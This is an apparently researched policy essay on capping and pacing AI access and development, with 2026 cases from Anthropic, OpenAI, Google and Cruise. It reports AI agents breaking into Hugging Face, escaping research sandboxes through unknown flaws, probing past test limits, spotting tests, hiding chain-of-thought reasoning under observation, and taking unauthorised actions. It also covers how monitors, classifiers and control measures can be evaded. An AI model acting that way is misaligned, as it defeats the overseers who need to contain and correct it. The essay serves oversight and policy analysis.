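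Layers of safeguards have the same problem. If three filters each independently miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. If the filters all rely on the same model and miss the same attacks, one in ten gets past. But a company that finds a flaw in a model it hosts can fix every copy at once, which it can't do with human staff.

### Controlling access

In 2022 Toby Shevlane gave the name *structured access* to keeping a model on the developer's own computers and letting people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then enforce rules on use, monitor users and withdraw access. The alternative is to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. In 2023 Irene Solaiman described the options as a gradient from fully closed to fully open models, with gradual release, hosted access and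 downloadable weights in between. According to Toh and Jain, she argued that each step towards openness gives up some control.

Developers now use most of this gradient. Some host their strongest models and reserve certain functions for approved users, while others publish their models' weights. By late 2025, at least twelve companies had published frameworks that describe the tests and safeguards they intend to apply as their models become more capable.

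Toh and Jain want regulators to take over part of the decision from developers. They propose three tiers of systems, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter access conditions at each level. A system's capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose would each indicate a tier, and the highest would apply, so a developer could not get a powerful model into an easier tier by calling it educational. But the regulator would have to measure capability accurately, and approved users would have the same reason to exaggerate their needs as the hospitals that once moved liver patients into intensive care.

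### Time to adapt

Access limits hold back a capability only until someone else can build it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, so more groups can afford it. They call this the *access effect*. Every group also gets better performance for its money, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

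If the first developer spends C to train a model, a smaller group has a budget of B, and the cost falls by a factor of g every year, the smaller group will catch up after

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years

With invented values of $100 million for C, $1 million for B and 3 for g, T is a little over four years.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She argues that trying to stop the spread permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls, because more and more people could build a model with that capability. She thinks society should instead use the buffer to prepare for a world in which the capability is common.

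In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe such preparation as societal adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They divide the measures into those that avoid, defend against or remedy harmful use. Against an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, police can deter the attackers, engineers can repair the weaknesses the attack would exploit, and the hospital can keep backups and paper records so that treatment continues. Adaptation raises the safe limit, in the sense used for airspace and wards.

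Adaptation has a lead time too. If hospitals need six years to replace their old software and the buffer lasts four, they will be exposed for two years. An access limit that lengthens the buffer by a year halves the exposure, but only if the hospitals use the extra year to keep replacing software. Without money and staff for that work, the limit only postpones the danger, as a flight cap does when nobody trains more controllers.

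The limit can even slow repairs if it keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. A model that finds software flaws is useful to the engineers who maintain the software, so they should be among the first to get it. A buffer is also much less useful against dangers that are hard to repair. Engineers can often fix a software flaw within days, but protecting a whole population against a new disease may take years.

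### Where AI differs from runways and wards

A lift has a rated load, and air traffic managers can estimate how many flights a controller can handle, but nobody knows the safe limit for AI. Testers can, however, run a model millions of times in a few days, while airlines need years to accumulate flight hours. If the chance of a disastrous answer were one in a million, three million tests would have only a 5% chance of producing none, so three million tests without a disastrous answer would be good evidence that the risk was lower.

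That reasoning holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. A model could therefore pass three million tests and still fail with its first real users. Governments face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

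A cap also can't limit the use of a model whose weights have been published, because anyone who downloads it can run as many copies as their computers allow. Toh and Jain point out that the developer can no longer monitor those copies, limit their requests, update their safeguards or switch them off. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's models, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge before release, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this.

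A dangerous user whom a hosted service turns away can therefore download a published model instead and use it with no monitoring. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. On that estimate, an access limit on a hosted model protects people mainly from abilities that appeared within the past year or so, and the adaptation buffer may be much shorter than training costs alone would suggest. Open weights also have benefits, including for oversight, since independent researchers can examine a model without its developer's permission.

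AI can also increase the capacity it uses. Unlike extra flights, which don't train air traffic controllers, extra copies of a model can review each other's work, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai service. If review caught a third of all serious bugs, two-thirds would still get through, so the volume of code could grow by half before as many got through as without review. That would not be enough for a threefold increase like the one He and colleagues observed, and a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may miss the same bugs.

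AI may speed up safety research too. The Next Web describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of a performance gap on an AI safety problem, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, so the comparison is better evidence about cost and speed than about skill. The experiment also covered only one problem, on which progress was easy to score.

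A cap on all use would also restrict these defensive uses. A company can avoid this by exempting reviewers and safety researchers from the cap, or by giving them a larger share of its existing computing power. Mint reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work.

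## Limits on access to AI systems in practice

In August 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise, a driverless taxi company, to halve its fleet. One of the company's cars in San Francisco had just collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency, and a passenger was hurt. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars at a time by day and 150 by night until the DMV had finished investigating.

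There were too few people to deal with the problems driverless cars caused. Investigators had to work out why the cars behaved as they did, and San Francisco's firefighters had complained for months that driverless cars got in their way. Cutting the fleet reduced the work for both groups, but the remaining cars ran the same software. On 2 October, 45 days after the request to cut the fleet, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

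Suppose, with invented figures, that the full fleet would have had one accident of this kind every 60 days on average. The chance of at least one in 45 days would be 1 − e^(−45/60), or 53%. On those figures, halving the fleet would have been worthwhile because it would have cut the chance to 31%, but only a software change could remove the fault.

On 24 October the DMV went beyond the cap and suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and updated the software in 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and absorbed what was left of the company.

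Cars sold in the United States have to meet federal safety standards written with human drivers in mind, such as those on mirrors and brake pedals. The federal road safety regulator can grant exemptions, but the long-standing limit is 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months. In 2020, for example, the regulator allowed the delivery company Nuro to deploy up to 5,000 driverless vehicles over two years. Bills in Congress have proposed much higher limits, including 100,000 in one that the House passed in 2017. The cap doesn't apply to driverless cars that meet all the standards, as an ordinary car with added sensors can, so it restricts unusual designs much more than driverless traffic.

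### Strong models for selected customers

AI developers have mostly limited who may use a model, or for what purpose, instead of capping the number of copies. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The recipients included large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used open-source programs, which could use the model to repair flaws before most potential attackers had access to it.

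Anthropic didn't have good enough safeguards against misuse, and software maintainers needed more time to make repairs. Anthropic could work on the safeguards itself. The Next Web reports that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Such blocking usually relies on *misuse classifiers*, programs that check requests and answers and stop those that look dangerous.

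Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone may use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. The limit therefore applies to the dangerous functions, and ordinary customers can use the rest of the model.

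The limit still burdens users whenever a classifier blocks a harmless request. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also claims that the new version's cyber and biology safeguards are as robust as the old ones, Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Both claims rest on the company's own results, but if both are right, better classifiers have made this form of rationing less disruptive without weakening it.

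In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers first, while officials reviewed the model's security risks. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A presidential order earlier that month had called on companies to submit new models for voluntary review, but officials and OpenAI were still working out a repeatable procedure.

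Approving customers one at a time creates its own queue. If officials could vet ten customers each working day, they would admit 100 in two weeks, roughly how long OpenAI expected the preview to last. The company hoped to release the model to the public if all went well, but outsiders could hardly check whether it had. OpenAI also argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

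OpenAI chose the next restriction itself. In August it determined that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber abilities, the most dangerous level in its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When the company began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, the general version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use those functions in full. Misuse detection was again the scarce capacity, and the company could again release most of the model without waiting for a complete solution.

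Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but kept it from the public for two weeks. At first, only a few testers, trusted partners and government users had access while Google continued its own tests, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google vetted organisations through a programme called Fairwind and forbade them to resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Without that rule, one approved customer could give access to many people Google had refused.

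On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Consumers needed a paid subscription, presumably for commercial reasons, since anyone could buy one. At launch Google had given no date for a public release, and it had always planned to begin with paying customers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the two weeks between launch and this wider release was a safety limit rather than an ordinary staged launch.

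### Did defenders use the time?

Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Suppose that half of all newly found flaws are still open after m days, half of those after another m days, and so on. The share still open after T days is then

S = 2^(−T/m)

If half of the remaining flaws were fixed every 60 days (m = 60, an invented figure), 86% would still be open after Argon's 13 days of restricted access, about 48% after the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and 12% after half a year. The protection from restricting access may last longer than these periods, because a company can open a model to the public and still block its most dangerous uses.

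Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in April 2026 that one new version of the browser fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. This is the clearest evidence that restricted access led to safer software. But Mozilla has full-time engineers and can update most of its users' browsers automatically, while a volunteer who maintains a small program has neither advantage. When Anthropic announced the restricted release two weeks before Mozilla's report, it withheld details of most of the flaws the model had found because more than 99% of them were still unpatched.

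Repairs can also be slow to reach users after they are made. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers corrected the source code in February 2026, before anyone knew that the error was a security risk, but didn't publish a new version then. OpenAI found the flaw that autumn while testing its own defences and told the developers, and new versions have since come out. Most users presumably went without the repair for roughly seven months after it was made. Early access for software developers would not have prevented this delay, because others still had to distribute and install the repair.

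### Pauses inside OpenAI

Limits on customers do not affect the copies of a model that a company runs for itself. OpenAI has also restricted its internal copies, mostly after something went wrong.

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met the limits of their test environment, but a new model for long tasks often kept looking for ways around those limits. OpenAI paused internal use of that model, then restored it with new monitoring. Supervision was the scarce capacity, because a model that makes many more attempts gives its monitors more to check. OpenAI planned to build stronger tests and safeguards from what it learned during limited use before it gave more people access. This resembles a cap that rises with demonstrated capacity, which works as long as the first problems are small.

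The same month, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks that let them execute code. It also tightened security there, and admits that this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Its staff then had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's research environments. Some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and means of shutting models down. It resumed training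 and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI's main assurance was that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a more difficult route. The company announced the end of the pause on 23 October, three weeks after the models had resumed running, so outsiders relying on public information could not have objected before the restart.

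How could OpenAI know that enough flaws had been found? One method is to have two teams search separately and see how many flaws both of them find. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with b in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / b

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 of these are the same. N is then 60. The teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when both consist of copies of one model. Human testers or agents from another company would make the comparison more informative.

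In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

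### Anthropic's hold on general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The scarce capacity in this case is misuse detection, and release depends on improving the classifiers.

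The six weeks in Johnson's title refer to a delay in training Anthropic's next model. Scripps News reports that the company moved the training from November to January, and distinguishes this delay from the hold on releases. The hold depends on the classifiers and has no stated end date, so a model could remain unreleased after January even if the training began on time.

On 9 November, three weeks before the hold, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations. They were its first frontier models since Amodei had called for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. Anthropic said at the time that Fable's strong safeguards allowed it to make the model available to all users, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

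The hold may have begun after 9 November, or it may cover only models stronger than Fable 5.2. Amodei's words fit the second explanation slightly better, because he referred to the standard that "more capable models" require. On that reading, the classifiers are good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for stronger models. Neither explanation involves a contradiction, but the hold is narrower than it may sound, because nobody lost access to a model they already had and Anthropic continued to sell its most advanced public model.

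The condition would be easier to judge if it included a number. Anthropic could promise, for example, to release the next model once outside testers had failed in 300 independent attempts to get past the classifiers. That would be good evidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed. The company would also need a limit on unnecessary blocks, since a classifier that refused every request would pass this test. Because attackers learn, the testers would have to start again after each important change.

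Anthropic had already used a condition of this kind with its own staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after some of its models took unauthorised actions during tests, and that each team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its former job. This gave product managers who wanted their engineers back a reason to get the repairs finished.

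Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is assigning more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures should make theft and accidents less likely, but they provide less evidence of whether the classifiers are improving, which the release hold depends on.

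Customers who don't want to wait can go elsewhere. OpenAI had also postponed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria. But Exame (2026) reports that the company released the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, so a hold by one of them can quickly lose its effect.

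In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic instead of simply taking its customers. He argues that responsible practices spread because they attract recruits and sometimes customers, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. That may work for practices that cost little, but it's less clear that it will work for a long delay in selling a company's best product. Anthropic also has shareholders to satisfy now, having gone public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared.

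### Models that stay inside the company

Some AI company employees want to go further and never release the strongest models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models that were hard to control in tests, and a discussion about keeping future models internal. The sources are anonymous and may be the most worried people at each company, but there are many of them.

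Anthropic replied, correctly, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Internal use removes most of the outsiders who might misuse a model, provided that nobody steals it, but the model can still do damage by itself, as the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face did. Agents inside a company may also have wider permissions than a customer would give them, and Anthropic was already running about 30,000 agents at a time in August. An internal model that works on the company's software may be able to weaken the controls on later models, and outside researchers can't examine it.

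An internal model therefore needs its own limits. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and restricted its use while staff continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls. These limits applied to the company's own work, and customers would not have noticed them.

Keeping a model inside a company also withholds its benefits, though the company can share some of what the model produces. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Exame reports that groups of mathematicians who check proofs by computer said they had formally verified it. They didn't need access to the model to check the proof. Exame adds that the result confirms one piece of mathematics, not the model's safety in other uses. Most outputs are also harder to check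 than a proof. For example, reviewers might miss a flaw in a large program written by an untrusted model.

### Limits that come from a shortage of chips

Companies also limit use because they don't have enough chips, and customers may find it hard to tell these limits from safety limits. In November 2026, Anthropic let subscribers on some plans spend up to half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable. Goel reports that it also gave eligible subscribers one to three resets of that allowance during the week, depending on how long they had subscribed. Anthropic's reason isn't clear. Large models need a lot of computing power, but extra allowances for loyal customers look like marketing.

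A good way to tell a capacity limit from a safety limit is to check whether a customer can pay to get past it. Someone who runs out of requests can usually buy more or wait a few days, and the limit applies whether they ask for a cake recipe or a computer virus. A safety limit depends on who the customer is or what they ask for. For example, a member of the public cannot get the restricted functions of Mythos by buying any subscription.

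A shortage of chips can still protect people by accident. Suppose a company has chips for 1,000 agents and enough reviewers for 1,200. The shortage keeps the load within the safe limit, and managers may never notice that they need a cap. If a new data centre then allows 3,000 agents, the load will far exceed what the reviewers can handle unless somebody sets a cap. Faster service also increases the load. Anthropic sells a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, so an agent in that mode can produce up to 2.5 times as much for its monitors to check each hour.

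### Who decided

The cases differ in which capacity was short, but the companies made most of the decisions themselves:

| Limit | Scarce capacity | What ended it, or was meant to | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's fleet, 2023 | Investigators and emergency crews | The end of an investigation, but a ban came first | State regulator |
| Mythos, from April 2026 | Misuse detection and software repair | Fable's safeguards, for most uses | Anthropic |
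| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government review | A preview that went well | Government and OpenAI |
| Astra's cyber functions, September 2026 | Misuse detection | No fixed end | OpenAI |
| Argon, September 2026 | Testing | Two more weeks of testing | Google |
| Use of tools by OpenAI's best models, September 2026 | Containment and monitoring | Repairs after attacks by its own agents | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Misuse detection | Better classifiers | Anthropic |

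A company knows its models best, but it also earns money when a limit ends. Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict of interest by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic thezvi welcomes the commitment but doubts that AI companies are keeping it in full, because they want to protect their trade secrets. Even an evaluator who sees everything can only report that a condition hasn't been met. Keeping the limit in place requires authority over the company, as the DMV had over Cruise.

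### Did any of the limits reduce harm?

No case provides strong evidence that a limit prevented harm. The most relevant data come from Anthropic's report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the only case in the report that involved the Fable or Mythos models was a campaign to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. One would expect so few cases if restricted access and strong safeguards worked.

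The reported cases might look the same if the limits on access didn't work. Fable 5 came out in June, so the public could have misused it for less than three of the nine months. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) warns that the cases are the most notable ones, not a survey, and that the newspaper has not verified them. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and the most skilful users of the strongest models may be the hardest to catch.

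Some people whom Fable refused may have turned to a rival's model or to one of Anthropic's older models, which had weaker safeguards. In that case, the limit would have reduced misuse of Fable by more than it reduced misuse overall. It could still have reduced harm if the older model was less able to help them. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

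There is better evidence that flaws were fixed than that harm was prevented. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, and OpenAI closed escape routes that its own agents had used. Each repair removed a real weakness, but nobody knows whether an attacker or a misbehaving agent would have found it. OpenAI could perhaps have run the same tests without pausing, but the pause kept its most capable models from using tools on systems with those escape routes. The case for the September pause is therefore stronger than the case for Argon's two weeks. For those two weeks, Google has reported faster coding and fewer reversed changes, but no comparable list of dangers removed.

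Companies could, with little effort, collect much better evidence on whether restricting a model helps defenders. When more qualified organisations apply for a restricted model than a company can vet in a month, the company could choose the order of access by lottery. It could then compare how many serious flaws the early and late groups repaired, and how often attackers broke into each. If the early group did no better, the restriction would be giving defenders little benefit while withholding the service from everyone else.

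## The argument for holding AI back until oversight catches up

Most limits on AI in 2026 applied to models that companies had already trained. That autumn, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing the development of new models so that the people who supervise AI could keep up.

### What Amodei and Pachocki proposed

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer (*recursive self-improvement*). The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every leading company to admit outside evaluators, and companies in democratic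 countries to agree on limits. He also wanted governments to seek an understanding with China.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting on its own, was postponing the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur reports that the model may still do safety and security work during that time, once staff have cleared it for internal use.

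Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, and to let an agency extend it. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that passes set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. But he opposes a full stop, and in the same essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

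On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on "common limits" on development and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Sam Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

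The case for such limits depends on five claims: that oversight capacity grows more slowly than capability, that the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, that somebody can measure the limit, that it binds everyone it needs to, and that people will use the extra time to improve oversight.

### Is oversight falling behind?

Suppose a company can safely oversee 1,000 units of AI work a day and now has 600. The work grows by 10% a month and oversight capacity by 4%. The work will reach the safe limit after

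t = ln(1,000/600) / ln(1.10/1.04) = 9.1 months

If the company slows the growth of the work to 6% a month, the work will take almost 27 months to catch up with oversight. If oversight grew by 10% a month, as the work does without a slowdown, the work would never catch up and the company would not need to slow down.

The best evidence on capability comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October. According to Tech Trenches, they found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

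There seems to be no comparable figure for oversight, but some of the main methods are getting worse. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

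AI can help oversight catch up by doing safety research, but only if it speeds up oversight by more than it speeds up capability. Anthropic's nine agents did far better than two people on one safety problem. But if AI doubles both growth rates in the example, to 20% and 8%, the work reaches the limit in less than five months instead of nine.

For now, AI seems unlikely to speed up safety research as much as capability research. Capability researchers have clear scores to improve, such as how well a model predicts text, while nobody has a good score for whether a model is trustworthy. People also have to check an automated safety researcher's work, which uses up some of the capacity it adds. Pachocki expects AI to help with monitoring but doubts that the help will match the possible acceleration in pretraining, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

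The exemption for safety work is one of the best parts of Amodei's plan because it gives overseers the newest model two weeks before capability researchers can use it. But safety work and capability research overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work.

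### Permanent harm and the cost of waiting

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei admits. His figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is a forecast about stronger agents that nobody has observed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automating AI research, but consider it less clear how much this would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be.

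The claim that the harm would be hard to reverse has stronger support. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that a company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a small cluster to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A government that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett classes developing such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

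Delay also does permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and future models might find other cures. Suppose a year's delay means that a million people die whom better AI would have saved. If the feared disaster would kill a billion people, the delay saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than

1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.1 percentage points

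If the disaster would kill ten million people, the delay has to lower its chance by ten percentage points. People who agree about the cures can therefore disagree about the delay if they imagine disasters of different sizes. This calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose much more from human extinction than from a year's wait.

Defenders of delay reply that a limit on new models leaves the existing ones in use. Albergotti argues in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that today's models could drive years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres. This greatly reduces what people lose from the delay, though a patient whose cure depends on a stronger model still has to wait.

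The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would make the limit conditional. Under the plan in its report, the government would decide beforehand which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and at what level. Companies that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff from the dangerous research to safety or to wider use of existing AI. Fist and Khan even suggest in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that with the right preparation AI could advance faster than it does today. Such preparation would be like opening new airspace sectors before the traffic arrives, and little would be lost if the danger turned out to be small.

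### What would the limit measure?

Pachocki wants to base the common limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

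A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of company code that its models have not seen in training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A score of 0.99 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens (assuming natural logarithms, which are standard). Free Press Journal lists what OpenAI saw its models do as the score fell:

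| Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Reason usefully step by step (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transform work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major new abilities |

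Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page equally well, so that the sum in brackets is −1,000 for both. If the first company's method splits the page into 1,250 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,500, their models score 0.80 and 0.67. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company, though the models are equally good.

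Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that didn't adjust for this would restrict Anthropic more. OpenAI staff answered that they had made no specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models in the example the same score. But companies would also have to agree on a sample of text that none of them had used in training.

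A more serious objection is that the score covers only pretraining. Companies then train their models further, for example by rewarding correct answers, and let them reason at length before they reply. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of the progress between the two came from this further training and reasoning, so a cap just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of it.

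Pachocki acknowledges this gap in his list of drawbacks, reproduced in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, and proposes combining perplexity with other measurements. He also warns that no model can reach a score of zero, because some text is unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement in score may come with a large gain in ability. Companies could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to worsen a model's score while barely reducing the abilities that matter.

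Regulators could instead limit the computing power used for training, which they can measure in the same way for every company. But Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better methods make any fixed threshold out of date. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁵ calculations to train would take about 10²⁴ at the slow rate and about 3 × 10²¹ at the fast one. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to lower the threshold whenever tests show that a smaller training run can match the results of an earlier, larger one.

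Regulators could still use a rough measure to decide when to send in outside testers. EUROCONTROL's rule that a controller is at capacity when busy for 70% of working time is also partly a judgement, and it's useful because everyone applies it the same way.

The milestone for lifting the limit is much less ready. Pachocki does not specify what it is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report summarised in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). One possible test is for outsiders to train models to secretly sabotage their own work. The limit would be lifted only when a company's monitors caught nearly all of these models. Some doubt would remain if the models detected the tests.

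### Rivals who don't slow down

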